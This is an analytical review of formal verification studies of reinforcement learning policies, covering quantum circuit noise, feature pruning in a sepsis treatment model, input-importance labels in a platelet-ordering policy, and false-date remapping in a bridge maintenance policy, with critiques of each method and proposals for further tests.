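Noise can also arise inside the policy. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) studies policies that run on a quantum circuit instead of an ordinary neural network. The policy observes the correct state, but the circuit that turns that state into an action makes errors.

The basic unit of such a circuit is the qubit. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on two numbers called amplitudes. The circuit first encodes the state's features as amplitudes. It then applies a series of gates, some of which rotate the qubits by angles learned in training. Measurements at the end determine the probability of each action. The encoding keeps only the ratios between features, so the circuit cannot distinguish the state (1, 2) from (2, 4).

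Gross inserted noise after every gate and compared four standard types. Their effects are easiest to see on a single qubit that would give 1 with probability 0.9 if measured immediately:

| Noise | Effect on the qubit | Probability of measuring 1 | At strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-flip | swaps 0 and 1 with probability p | 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.82 |
| Phase-flip | reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1 with probability p | 0.9 | 0.90 |
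| Depolarizing | causes a bit-flip, a phase-flip or both, each with probability p/3 | 0.9 − 0.53p | 0.85 |
| Amplitude damping | makes a 1 decay to 0 with probability γ | 0.9 · (1 − γ) | 0.81 |

A phase-flip doesn't affect a measurement made immediately afterward, but later gates can turn the sign change it causes into a different probability. Errors also accumulate as circuits get longer. The paper's example circuit has four qubits and 24 trainable gates. If each of these gates had a 1% chance of an error, about 21% of runs would contain at least one error.

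To build the Markov chain, Gross computed the noisy circuit's action probabilities in each reachable state and used them to weight the transitions, as for any stochastic policy. No sampling is necessary, because a classical computer can calculate the effect of the noise directly for a small circuit. He trained one quantum policy and one ordinary neural network for each of three tasks. Without noise, the results were as follows:

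| Event | Quantum policy | Neural network | Time, quantum | Time, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: chicken gets across | 0.621 | 0.7 | 84 s | 4 s |
| Frozen Lake: agent reaches the goal | 0.03 | 0.04 | 6 s | 0.2 s |
| Frozen Lake: agent stays on the top edge until it falls into a certain hole | 0.124 | 0.061 | 1.19 s | 0.05 s |
| Ski: skier reaches the goal | 0.437 | 0.45 | 0.5 s | 0.03 s |

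The quantum policy was worse on every query. Both kinds of policy were poor at Frozen Lake, and Gross did not try to train strong ones. In each row the two chains had the same number of states and transitions, because both policies give every action a positive probability. The quantum policy's longer times come from simulating its circuit.

Increasing bit-flip or depolarizing noise lowered the probability of reaching the goal in all three tasks, and depolarizing noise did the most damage overall. In Ski, however, phase-flip noise helped slightly. Weak amplitude damping there raised the probability to 27% above the neural network's result, or about 0.57 if that is a relative increase, but stronger damping removed the gain.

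Ski is simple enough to show how noise can help. The skier starts in state 1 and finishes in state 6, and has to choose left in odd-numbered states and right in even-numbered ones. If every wrong choice is a crash, which fits the size of the chain, the skier needs five correct choices in a row. A 0.437 probability of finishing then corresponds to choosing correctly about 85% of the time, and 0.57 to about 89%. Damping pulls every qubit towards 0, which may happen to push the policy slightly towards the correct actions, and a slight push is enough to produce this improvement.

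The same calculation shows why the gain must disappear when noise is very strong. Such noise erases the difference between states, so the policy chooses left with the same probability q everywhere. Success requires going left at three of the five choices and right at the other two, which has probability q³(1 − q)², at most 0.035. The policy therefore almost always crashes, and further noise cannot harm it because it already ignores the state.

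The improvement is weak evidence that noise is useful in quantum policies. It occurred in only one of three tasks, with a single trained policy. That policy had plenty of room to improve, since a skier who always chose correctly would be certain to reach the goal. Longer training might have improved the policy more than noise did.

The calculation is exact only for the assumed noise. Real devices have errors that nobody has fully described, and some of them change over time, which Gross's method cannot represent. *From Classical Data to Quantum Advantage* (2025) compared real and simulated noise by running an algorithm for estimating a policy's value on an IonQ quantum computer and on IonQ's simulation of that machine's noise. The real noise distorted the estimates more than the simulated noise did for a policy with a true value of 0.45, but neither had a noticeable effect for a deterministic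 policy.

Gross suggests using the curves to choose hardware. If a policy stays safe up to a depolarizing rate of 0.05, for example, one can look for a device whose gates have error rates below that. This works only for small circuits, because describing the noisy state of n qubits takes a table of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ numbers, or 256 entries for four qubits and about a trillion for 20. A circuit small enough to verify this way can also run on an ordinary computer, so there may be little reason to use a quantum one.

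## A sepsis treatment policy with its inputs removed one at a time

A sensor can also fail completely, and a hospital may not record a value that the policy takes as input. Removing an input and recomputing the safety probability shows how much the policy relies on it. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) introduced this test as part of a method called VERINTER. Gross later used it on a policy that chooses treatments for patients with sepsis, and concluded that the policy may rely more on its own last dose than on the patient's condition.

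### Cutting an input out of the network

The first layer of a neural network multiplies each feature by a set of weights and adds up the results. If fᵢ is the value of feature i, neuron j in this layer receives

zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ · fᵢ,

where bⱼ is a constant. Feature pruning sets all the weights Wⱼᵢ that belong to one feature to zero, so that the feature no longer affects the action. The other weights stay as training left them. VERINTER then builds the Markov chain again with the pruned network and compares the two safety probabilities.

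The product Wⱼᵢ · fᵢ is also zero when fᵢ is 0, so pruning a feature has the same effect as leaving the network unchanged and always setting that feature to 0 in its input. Pruning is therefore a special case of feature remapping in which every true value maps to 0.

Gross and Spieker tested one feature in each of five tasks:

| Task | Event | Feature removed | Probability before | Probability after |
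|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | no collision within 100 steps | `x` position | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Taxi | both jobs finished | passenger's x location | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | chicken gets across | `px0` | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Stock trading | no bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 1 |
| Crazy Climber | no fall | `px1` | 0 | 0 |

The agent that dodges obstacles depends heavily on its x position. The taxi still always finishes both jobs without the passenger's x location, perhaps because its other inputs are enough. For example, if no two of the fixed pick-up places are in the same row, the y location alone identifies the place.

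The table covers only one feature per task, so it can't show which inputs matter most to any of these policies. The figures in the last row are probably the probability of falling, although the row is labelled "no fall". A probability of 0 for "no fall" would mean that the climber always falls, but Gross and Spieker write that this policy avoids falls.

Pruning tests a single permanent error, so a result of no change can't show that a policy is robust to other errors. In the stock-trading task, removing the selling price altogether doesn't change the probability of bankruptcy, but in the earlier attacks, the worst errors of one unit in that price raised the probability from 0 to 0.81. The two experiments may have used different trained policies, but both results could hold for the same one. A policy that always receives a price of 0 may stop trading and keep its money, while an attacker can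 choose the moment when a false price does the most damage.

### A model built from patient records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) turned the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, from a database covering 2001 to 2012, into an MDP for testing reinforcement learning algorithms.

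They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the resulting snapshots into 713 clusters of similar condition, each of which is a state. Three more states mark the end of treatment, and Gross added a start state that leads to the clusters with the same probabilities as in the admissions data, for a total of 717 states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, including none. To estimate the transition probabilities, Choudhary and colleagues counted how often patients in one cluster moved to each of the others after a given treatment. A patient counts as a survivor if she is alive after 90 days.

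The model checker identifies each state only by a number. Whenever the policy chooses a treatment, COOL-MC uses that number to look up 47 clinical features, such as age, blood pressure, blood test results and recent doses, each averaged over the snapshots in the cluster. COOL-MC keeps these features outside the model because including them produces files of several gigabytes, which exhaust the computer's memory before the model has loaded.

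Counting gives unreliable estimates for treatments that doctors rarely gave, so Choudhary and colleagues accept a treatment in a given state only if it occurs there more than 20 times in the records. When they lowered this threshold to 5, the highest achievable survival probability rose from 0.88 to 0.96, although only 77% of the real patients survived. They suspect the optimal policy relied on rare treatments that happened to precede a recovery. Some of this luck may remain at the threshold of 20, so "optimal" means optimal in the model, not necessarily for real patients. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using it to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

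### Copying the optimal policy

The model is small enough for Storm to compute an optimal treatment for every state. Gross first trained a network to reproduce these choices from the 47 features, an approach called behavioural cloning. He then trained it further by reinforcement learning on 25,000 simulated patients, using a shield, a program that checks each action before it takes effect. If the network proposed a suboptimal treatment, the shield replaced it with a randomly chosen optimal one.

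The network can't have learned much about survival in the second phase. The shield ensured that every simulated patient received optimal treatment whatever the network proposed, so good and bad proposals led to the same survival rate. The network's skill probably comes almost entirely from the first phase.

The finished policy's survival probability is 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model. The Markov chain it induces contains all 717 states but only 35,045 of the full MDP's 112,821 transitions. The policy gives no treatment in 32.4% of states and the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors in 20.4%. About 22% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, and 54% receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point.

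### How much a missing input can cost

Storm also computed the lowest survival probability of any policy, 0.633. A policy picks some treatment in every state whatever it observes, so its survival probability must be between 0.633 and 0.8751. Removing an input therefore can't lower survival by more than 0.242 in this model, and neither can an attacker who controls all 47 features. Neither can raise survival, because the original policy is already optimal.

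The pruned policy would lose the full 0.242 only if it repeatedly picked the worst treatment. Choudhary and colleagues found that a policy choosing at random has a survival probability of 0.78, the same as their estimate for the doctors. If pruning made the policy's choices random, its survival probability would therefore fall by about 0.095, which is a better reference for judging a drop than the theoretical maximum.

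Random choices do this well partly because the model never exposes patients to the actual effects of treatments that doctors rarely gave in their state. In the original benchmark, such a treatment has the same effect as a random choice among the common ones. Gross's version seems to leave the rare treatments out altogether, because its full MDP has only about three times as many transitions as the policy's chain. It would have roughly 25 times as many if every state allowed all 25 actions. If the rare treatments are missing, part of any measured drop could come from COOL-MC's alphabetical rule for replacing unavailable actions.

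In either version, a policy that is missing an input can only choose among treatments that doctors regularly gave to similar patients. A real hospital system without this restriction could do far more harm than is possible in the model.

The probabilities of other events are also bounded. For example, the probability of surviving without ever entering a state in the worst quarter for organ failure lies between 0.30 and 0.47, so a missing input could change it by at most 0.17.

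### The dose from the previous four hours

Gross pruned the features one at a time and plotted the resulting drops in survival as a bar chart. Survival dropped most when he pruned `input_4hourly`, the total intravenous fluid the patient received in the previous four hours.

He checked this result with a second method, permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the states and leaves the other 46 features unchanged. If the policy then often chooses a different treatment, the feature is important. Unlike pruning, this method doesn't change the network's weights, and it ranks the features separately for each state. The previous fluid dose ranked first in 93.4% of the 717 states. Gross and colleagues later used the same two methods on a policy for ordering blood platelets. For bridge maintenance, they instead used gradient saliency, which measures how strongly the network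 responds to a tiny change in each input.

Permutation importance measures changes in treatment, which may not affect survival because a state can have several equally good treatments. The 93.4% figure also doesn't measure how far the top-ranked feature is ahead of the next. A feature that changes the treatment in 30% of shuffles ranks first even if the next feature changes it in 29%. Pruning does measure the effect on survival, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

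Gross infers from these results that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Later in the paper, he writes without the "may" that it "has learned an autoregressive dosing heuristic". Such a policy could do well in the model, where past doses and the patient's condition are closely linked, but fail in a hospital with different treatment practices.

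A policy can reasonably pay attention to past doses, just as a good doctor would want to know how much fluid a patient has just had. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained sepsis policies with and without the treatment history, using 7,956 patients from the same database. The doctors had given no vasopressors at 84% of time points. A policy trained with the history gave none at 40%, but one trained without it prescribed them every time. The researchers explain that the harm from too much fluid or too many vasopressors builds up over time, so a policy that can't take past doses into account will overestimate the benefit of another dose.

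The important part of Gross's claim is therefore that the policy neglects the patient's condition. His own survival figure makes this less likely than it sounds, because to match the optimum, the network has to choose an optimal treatment in practically every state that affects survival. It has to distinguish between patients who have had the same dose but need different treatments. A rule based only on the approximate size of the last dose could match the optimum only if the optimal policy happened to follow such a rule.

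### Zero is also a reading

At the crossing, the road sensor looked vital or harmful depending on the constant that replaced its reading. Pruning always replaces the reading with 0, so its result depends on what 0 stands for. If 0 means a clear road, pruning makes the robot more dangerous, but if 0 means a car, pruning makes it wait forever.

For the sepsis policy, the meaning of 0 depends on the units. If fluids are measured in millilitres, 0 means the patient has had none in the last four hours, which is true of many patients. ICU-Sepsis supplies normalised features, which usually means 0 is the average. Gross doesn't state whether the network received these normalised values or values in ordinary clinical units.

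If the inputs were in clinical units, pruning would set heart rate or temperature to 0, a value that no living patient has and that the network would not have been trained on, so its output could be almost anything. This is a serious objection to pruning in general, but it does little to explain why the fluid dose came first. A fluid dose of 0 is ordinary, and impossible values should, if anything, make the vital signs look too important.

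Unfamiliar combinations of values are a bigger problem. The network trained on only about 700 sets of 47 numbers, so changing one number usually produces a set that was not in its training data. For example, it may have to choose a treatment for a patient who has had no fluids recently but whose blood pressure and fluid balance show the effects of a large dose. Permutation importance uses only real values of each feature, but it also produces implausible patients like this.

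### Inputs that duplicate each other

Suppose the robot at the crossing has two sensors, each showing 0 for a clear road and 1 for a car, and waits if the sum of the readings is above 0.5. When a car is there, the sum is 2. If we prune either sensor alone, the sum is 1 and the robot still waits, so the collision probability stays at 0.01. Pruning one sensor at a time therefore makes each look useless, but if we prune both, the robot always goes and the collision probability rises to 0.108.

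If the robot waits only when the sum is above 1.5, pruning either sensor makes it go in front of cars. The two robots have the same sensors and behave identically as long as both sensors work. Their pruning results differ because one network needs both readings and the other needs only one.

A patient's condition affects many of the 47 features. For example, the SOFA score summarises organ failure partly from blood pressure and blood tests, which the policy also receives directly. If we prune the score, the network still has most of the information that went into it. The policy could therefore respond strongly to the patient's condition even if no single measure of it looked important. Fewer features describe past doses, so each of them may be harder to replace. This is the most damaging objection to Gross's interpretation, because he compares one dosing feature with many overlapping measures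 of health.

VERINTER's other experiments also suggest that the effects of separate cuts don't simply add up. Gross and Spieker removed growing shares of the connections in the first layer of the taxi's network, and the probability of finishing both jobs rose slightly once they had cut about 42% of them. The intact policy always finished both jobs, so the probability must have dropped earlier, and some of the later cuts made up for part of the damage.

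### Large numbers and memorised states

A network's initial weights are usually random and similar in size for all inputs, so a feature with large values has more influence from the start. Two patients' fluid doses might differ by 500 millilitres and their blood pH by only 0.1, even if the pH difference is medically more important. Training can correct this imbalance, but is unlikely to if the network already chooses the right treatments.

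The resulting reliance would be real, and both of Gross's methods would detect it. But it would result from the choice of units, and rescaling the inputs and retraining could reduce it. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a patient's total fluid balance can be an even larger number than the last four-hour dose, and it did not rank first.

If the inputs were normalised, most differences in scale would disappear, but some would remain because each state's features are averages over a cluster. A feature that varies randomly within every cluster has similar averages across states, while one that differs between clusters keeps a wide range. Choudhary and colleagues published the averages for all states, so anyone can check whether the fluid dose has an unusually wide range.

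Memorisation is harder to rule out. The network has four layers of 512 neurons, with roughly 800,000 weights, more than a thousand for each state. The model checker tested it on the same states for which it had learned the optimal treatment. A network that had only memorised the treatment for each state would also achieve a survival probability of 0.8751, even if it had learned nothing about sepsis that applies to a new patient.

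A memorising network needs features that distinguish the states, whatever they mean medically. The average fluid dose may suit this purpose, since two clusters will rarely have exactly the same average unless nobody in them received any fluids. The network could use a dose of 212.4 to recognise one state and 213.1 to recognise another, and choose different treatments for them. Pruning this input would then cause a large drop in survival even though the policy followed no dosing habit.

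The ranking may also be specific to this one network. Gross, Betten and Spieker had already trained networks that behave identically but rely on different features. Lu and colleagues found that even the treatments can vary. When they ran the same training from five random starting points, the policies' estimated values were similar, but the share of time points without vasopressors ranged from 27% to 48%.

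### Tests that would separate the explanations

Gross's pruning test does establish that, in the model, this network loses more survival when the previous fluid dose is stuck at 0 than when any other single input is. That is useful to a hospital deciding which data connection needs a backup, especially if its software records missing values as 0. To find out why the network depends on the dose, one needs further tests:

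| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy follows a dosing habit | Compare the chosen fluid level with the previous one in every state | The new level closely follows the old one |
| The value 0 is misleading | Fix the dose at other values that occur in the model | The drop in survival depends strongly on the value |
| Many inputs describe the patient's condition | Remove all of them together | Survival falls at least as much as without the dose |
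| The dose has a wider range than other inputs | Give all inputs the same range and train again | The dose no longer comes first |
| The network has memorised the states | Leave some states out of training | It often chooses badly in those states |

The first three tests need no new training, and with only 717 states they should be quick. In the third, setting dozens of features to 0 at once would disrupt almost any network, so it would be better to give each state all the condition features of another, randomly chosen state while keeping its own treatment history. The values would then be real and consistent with each other, and no overlapping feature could reveal the patient's true condition. One could compute the survival probability for many such shuffles and compare the average with the result of shuffling the treatment history in the same way.

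If Gross is right, shuffling the patients' conditions should barely reduce survival, while shuffling their treatment histories should reduce it a lot. If shuffling the conditions instead lowers survival to around 0.78, then without them the policy does no better than random treatment, so it can't be relying on past doses alone.

Training a new network without the fluid dose, as Lu and colleagues did with the whole treatment history, would test whether the dose is necessary for doing well on this benchmark. The other 46 features probably still distinguish almost all the states, so the new network could well reach 0.8751 again. That would show the dose is unnecessary, even though the original network needs it.

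## A platelet ordering policy and the situations in which each input matters

Feature pruning gives one number per input for the whole policy, so it can't show when the policy uses that input. A blood bank's policy may need the weekday only on Fridays, when it has to order enough for the weekend, and an average over all days can hide this. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*, introduced a method that labels each state of the chain with the feature that matters most to the policy there. PCTL queries can then use these labels to ask about such situations.

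### Labelling states with an input

Gross used such labels in a 2026 study of a policy that orders blood platelets. He derived them using permutation importance, the shuffling test he also used on the sepsis policy. Each state is labeled with the feature that, when shuffled, most often changes the policy's action there. For example, `imp_d` marks the states where the weekday, `d`, matters most, and P(◇≤10 imp_d) is the probability of reaching such a state within 10 steps.

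A made-up policy shows what this adds to a single ranking of the inputs. A blood bank orders 12 units of platelets on Fridays and 6 on other weekdays, but nothing if it has more than 20 units in stock. On each day, stock is above 20 units in 30% of states.

| State | Action changes after shuffling the weekday | Action changes after shuffling the stock | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday, stock 20 or less | 20% | 30% | stock |
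| Friday, stock 20 or less | 80% | 30% | weekday |
| Any weekday, stock above 20 | 0% | 70% | stock |

The weekday is the most important input in only 14% of states, so a single ranking would put stock well ahead of it. The labels show that the weekday matters most on exactly the Fridays when the bank needs to order.

Gross proposes the query P(◇(friday ∧ ¬imp_d)) to detect whether a policy ignores the weekday on Fridays. For the made-up policy, the answer would be 1 if the bank is sure to have more than 20 units on some Friday. The policy still uses the weekday sensibly, because with that much stock it orders nothing on any day. Restricting the query to Fridays with low stock would give 0. Even then, a label other than `imp_d` would mean only that another input ranked higher than the weekday, possibly by a small margin.

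### The blood bank

Platelets keep for about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many has to throw some away. The model describes a regional blood bank in the Netherlands with room for 30 units, each representing four real units. The policy's inputs are the weekday, the stock in five age classes from `x1` (one day left) to `x5` (freshest), the pending order, and a marker for the phase of the day.

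Each day takes two steps. The policy places an order, and then random demand uses up the oldest units first. Any units left in `x1` expire, and the order arrives the next morning. Average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The bank can't order at weekends, so Friday's order helps cover Saturday, Sunday and Monday, when demand averages 11.5 units in total. Each of the other orders arrives one day before the next one, and demand between the two deliveries averages 5 to 8 units.

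Over 200 steps, or 100 days, the store has a 2.9% chance of running empty and a 1.05% chance of filling up under the trained policy. If the risk stayed constant, the store would run empty at least once in about 10% of years. The lowest achievable probabilities are about 3 in 10 billion for an empty store and 0 for a full one, so the policy is far from optimal. The policy's chain has 5,209 states, compared with 1.68 million in the full model.

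The query counts the bank as running out only when its store is empty, so it can miss a shortage. Each morning's stock includes the previous day's order, so the store can be empty only after a day with no order. Suppose the bank starts Wednesday with 10 units, orders 6, and then needs 13. It is three units short, but it has 6 units on Thursday morning, so the query doesn't count the shortage. The training penalty does count shortages, adding 5 points for each missing unit, as well as 1 for each expired unit. At its best during training, the policy averaged a penalty of about 47 points per episode of up to 100 days, which could mean about nine missing units, 47 expired ones or some mixture.

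A full store is an equally poor measure of waste. The store fills up only if the policy orders as much as will fit, and then there is no demand and nothing expires. A policy that always leaves room for one unit never fills the store, even if it throws away many platelets.

Gross also computed the probability that the store runs empty without its stock ever having been below 5 units before. It is 0.015, and he concludes that roughly half of all stockouts come with a warning. But this counts low stock at any earlier time as a warning, even if stock recovered weeks before the stockout, so the share of stockouts with a useful warning may be smaller.

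In another test, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy chooses 14 in 11.8% of the chain's states, yet the probability of an empty store fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287. He infers that the policy places these orders when stock is plentiful. The definition of "empty" could also explain the result, because an order of 6, like an order of 14, guarantees that the store isn't empty the next morning.

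### Removing inputs from the ordering policy

Gross reports the effects of pruning as percentage changes. Converted into probabilities, the main results are:

| Input removed | Store empty within 200 steps | Store full within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | 0.0105 |
| `x5`, freshest stock | 0.33 | 0.0102 |
| `x4` | 0.29 | 0.0128 |
| `x2` | 0.020 to 0.029 | 0.0118 |
| `x1`, oldest stock | 0.020 to 0.029 | 0.0144 |
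| Weekday | 0.020 to 0.029 | about 0.0105 |
| Pending order | 0.029 | 0.0105 |

Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on the amount of fresh stock to prevent shortages. The direction of the effect is odd, though, because fixing `x5` at 0 understates the stock in the policy's input, and a sensible policy would then order more and run out less often.

COOL-MC's alphabetical rule for replacing unavailable actions may explain this. An order is available only if the store has room for it. If the pruned policy orders too much, the tool replaces the order with `pr_0`, which orders nothing. The store can run empty only after a day without an order, so this replacement could cause the event that the query counts. Counting how often the pruned policy chooses an order that doesn't fit would show how much of the increase comes from the rule.

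The study's best evidence about Fridays comes from removing the weekday input. The model numbers the days from 0 for Monday, so without this input the policy treats every day as a Monday. The probability of an empty store then falls slightly, so whatever the policy does differently on Fridays doesn't seem to prevent the store from running empty.

Removing the pending order has no effect. Yesterday's order has already arrived when the policy places a new one, so the pending order is probably always 0 at that point, and fixing it at 0 changes nothing. This is a simpler explanation than Gross's suggestion that the policy has learned to get enough information from the stock alone.

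### How soon each label appears

The study's only numerical results from the labels are average waiting times, the expected number of steps before the chain first reaches a state with a given label:

| Most important input | Average wait in steps | In days |
|---|---|---|
| `x1`, oldest stock | 0 | 0 |
| Weekday | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Pending order | about 9.5 | 4.8 |
| `x5`, freshest stock | about 10.7 | 5.4 |
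| `x3` | 20.9 | 10.4 |

These times don't rank the inputs by importance. A long wait means only that an input takes longer to come first, and an input with a short wait might come first once and never again. The wait of 20.9 steps for `x3` therefore doesn't support Gross's claim that it "dominates". He also concludes that the age classes dominate the policy's choices, but showing this would require knowing how often each label occurs.

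An average wait can be finite only if the chain is certain to reach the label, so an "eventually" query for any of the five inputs would return 1. Because the model runs forever, the Friday query would also return 1 if a Friday state without the label `imp_d` keeps recurring, even once in a thousand years. Gross doesn't report an answer to the Friday query, but a 1 would reveal little. The long-run share of low-stock Fridays on which the weekday ranks first among the inputs would be more useful.

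In the sepsis study, Gross did report such a probability. With probability 1.0, a patient reaches a state in which the previous fluid dose is the most important input. This is not surprising, since 93.4% of all states have this label. The query also doesn't distinguish a patient who passes through one such state from a patient who never leaves them. P(imp_input_4hourly U survived) would, because it is the probability that the patient survives and the dose ranks first at every step until then.

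Queries have one clear advantage over counting states, because they account for how likely the policy is to reach each state. The platelet policy takes about 400 million steps on average, or more than half a million years, to order 19 units for the first time. States that rare have the same weight as an ordinary Monday in a percentage of all states, but they have practically no effect on a query limited to 200 steps.

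### A label for an input that has no effect

Removing the pending order from the policy's inputs changes neither safety probability, but it is the most important input in some states that the policy is certain to reach, so labeling it unimportant would be misleading.

Two features of the method could cause this. First, the tool also labels states in the demand phase and at weekends, when the network's output has no effect on the environment. Shuffling the pending order can still change that output. Second, shuffling can give the policy a pending order at a time of day when there never is one. Labelling only the states where the policy's output has an effect, and shuffling values only among those states, would avoid both problems.

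The probability of reaching a label is exact in the same sense as the probability of an empty store. But the label comes from a heuristic score, so this probability is no more reliable than that score for explaining why the policy acts as it does.

### Important neurons in different parts of a task

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also studied which inputs matter in which situations, but they looked at the neurons inside the network. They used the model checker to collect the states that belong to a given query and measured how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons correlates across those states. They then ranked the neurons with PageRank, which gives a neuron a high score if it correlates with other high-scoring neurons. Each input has its own neuron, so this also ranks the inputs.

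Gross and Spieker compared a taxi's first job (12 states) with its first two jobs together (206 states). For one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, the x coordinate of the destination and the number of finished jobs. For two jobs, they were the destination and the number of finished jobs. As a check, they pruned the top inputs. The probability of finishing one job fell from 1 to 0, and the probability of finishing two from 1 to 0.25. They suggest that the pruned policy picks one of four destinations at random. But the policy is deterministic, so the taxi more likely always drives to the same destination, which is right for one passenger in four.

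This check shows that the taxi needs at least some of these inputs, but not that the ranking is correct. Removing several inputs at once might disable the taxi whichever ones they were, so the test should be repeated with low-ranked inputs for comparison. The ranking for one job is also suspicious because the first passenger always has the same destination. In those 12 states, the destination and the number of finished jobs can change only once the job is done, so their correlations with other neurons can't reflect how the taxi uses them during the job.

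Gross and Spieker also divided the 206 states by how much the choice of action matters. They called a state critical if the network's estimates for the best and worst actions differed by at least 100 points, and 22 states met this threshold. The destination ranked highly in both critical and non-critical states. The top three inputs included whether the passenger was on board only in critical states, and the taxi's x position only in non-critical states. For a cleaning robot, the ranking was the same for two different events, so separating situations doesn't always reveal a difference.

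### Identical behaviour, different rankings

In their study of policies that behave identically, Gross and colleagues trained 100 networks to copy the same optimal taxi policy. Of these, 82 produced the same Markov chain and finished five jobs with probability 1. The researchers then ranked each network's inputs by how strongly its output responds to tiny changes in them. In the 21 rankings they list, the fuel level is second or third, and the taxi's x position ranges from second to fourth. A query that uses labels based on such scores could therefore return different results for two policies, even though all their ordinary safety probabilities are the same.

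The input `done` comes first in all 21 rankings. If it marks the end of a run, as its name suggests, it has the same value whenever the taxi has to make a decision. Shuffling it would then have no effect, even if the network would respond strongly to a change in its value. The label may therefore depend more on the choice of score than on the policy.

The differences between the networks are real, though. When the researchers tested five of the identical policies on finishing seven jobs instead of five, the probability of success ranged from 0 to 1. They didn't test whether the rankings could be used to predict which policies would fail.

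In *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026) start from a formal definition of importance in an MDP and compute importance scores with methods for constructing policies. These scores apply to states and whole paths, not to the inputs of a neural network.

For inputs, one could base the label on the safety probability itself. Let xₕ(s) be the probability that the store runs empty within h steps from state s, and let a′ be the action the policy takes when one input has a false value in that state only. If the policy sees correct values from then on, the error changes the probability by

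Σₛ′ Tr(s, a′, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′) − xₕ(s).

Averaging the size of this change over the possible false values gives a score for each input in each state. The model checker already has most of the necessary probabilities, and would have to extend the chain only where a′ leads to new states. The score is 0 wherever the policy has no choice, as in the demand phase, so the pending order could no longer rank first there. But the score covers only one error at a time, so it would miss harm that arises only when an input is wrong on several days.

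## A bridge maintenance policy given false dates and coarse inspections

Feature remapping, which replaces each value of an input with one fixed other value, can also test a specific suspicion about a policy. In March 2026, Gross used it on a policy that plans repairs for three bridges over 20 years. He suspected that the policy neglects the bridges near the end of that period, when a collapse would come too late to count. He tested this by replacing the true date in the policy's input with a false one.

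### Three bridges and one budget

Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), the scale of the US National Bridge Inventory. It starts at 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability and, if left alone, drops by at most one level a year. Every year the policy chooses no maintenance, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units respectively. All three bridges share a budget of 10 units per four-year cycle, and unspent money does not carry over. The run ends after 20 years or as soon as one bridge fails.

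The policy has seven inputs: the three conditions, the remaining budget, the year, the position in the budget cycle (0 to 3), and a flag that shows whether the model has drawn the starting conditions.

Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55%, compared with a lowest achievable probability of 0. A bridge becomes critical (a condition of 2 or less) in 11.9% of runs, so about 30% of those runs end in a failure.

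Gross warns that these figures are not forecasts for real bridges. He took the transition probabilities for conditions 4 to 7 from the cables in a cable-stayed bridge maintenance task that Wei, Jin and Li (2019) designed in *Reinforcement Learning in the Maintenance of Civil Infrastructures*. He made up the other probabilities, including those for the rapid decay from condition 3 downwards, which every failing bridge goes through.

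### Coarse inspections of one bridge

In the first test, the policy received only three condition levels for bridge 1, with ratings of 0 to 3 reported as 2, 4 to 6 as 5, and 7 to 9 as 7. The failure probability was 0.03542, compared with 0.03547 for exact ratings. Gross concludes that a rough classification of bridge 1 is enough for this policy.

That conclusion holds in the model without retraining, because the network and the map together form a policy that needs only three levels for bridge 1 and fails with probability 3.54%. But a policy that never loses a bridge might need the exact rating, for example to repair a bridge just in time.

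The result also doesn't show that the policy needs even three levels. The map never shifts a reading by more than two points, and the policy may give bridge 1 much the same repairs whatever its condition. Always setting the reading to 7 would test this. If the failure probability stayed at 3.5%, the policy would not need inspections of bridge 1.

Real inspections would be less reliable than the map, which always puts the bridge in the right group. A trial with 49 inspectors from 25 US state agencies suggested that only 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average. A bridge in condition 7 can therefore easily receive a 6, and the policy would then see 5 instead of 7. To include such errors, one would have to add random noise to the condition before applying the map.

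The three groups also differ from the official ones. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculation of National performance management measures for assessing bridge condition* classifies 7 to 9 as good, 5 and 6 as fair, and 0 to 4 as poor. Gross's test gives the policy a 5 for a bridge in condition 4, so the policy receives a fair rating for an officially poor bridge. An agency that records only the official classes can't rely on this result.

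### Coarsening the whole scale

Gross suggests that three or five levels could replace the ten-point scale, which would make the model smaller and speed up training and verification "without measurable safety loss". He tested only bridge 1, and only one way of dividing the scale into three groups. He describes the three bridges as heterogeneous, so the other two may need more precise ratings. Errors that are harmless on one bridge could also matter when all three readings are coarse, because the bridges share one budget. Remapping all three conditions at once would test this in a single run.

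In that run, only the policy's input was coarse, and the bridges still decayed through all ten levels. A model with three levels would change how they decay, so even a good result wouldn't justify using one.

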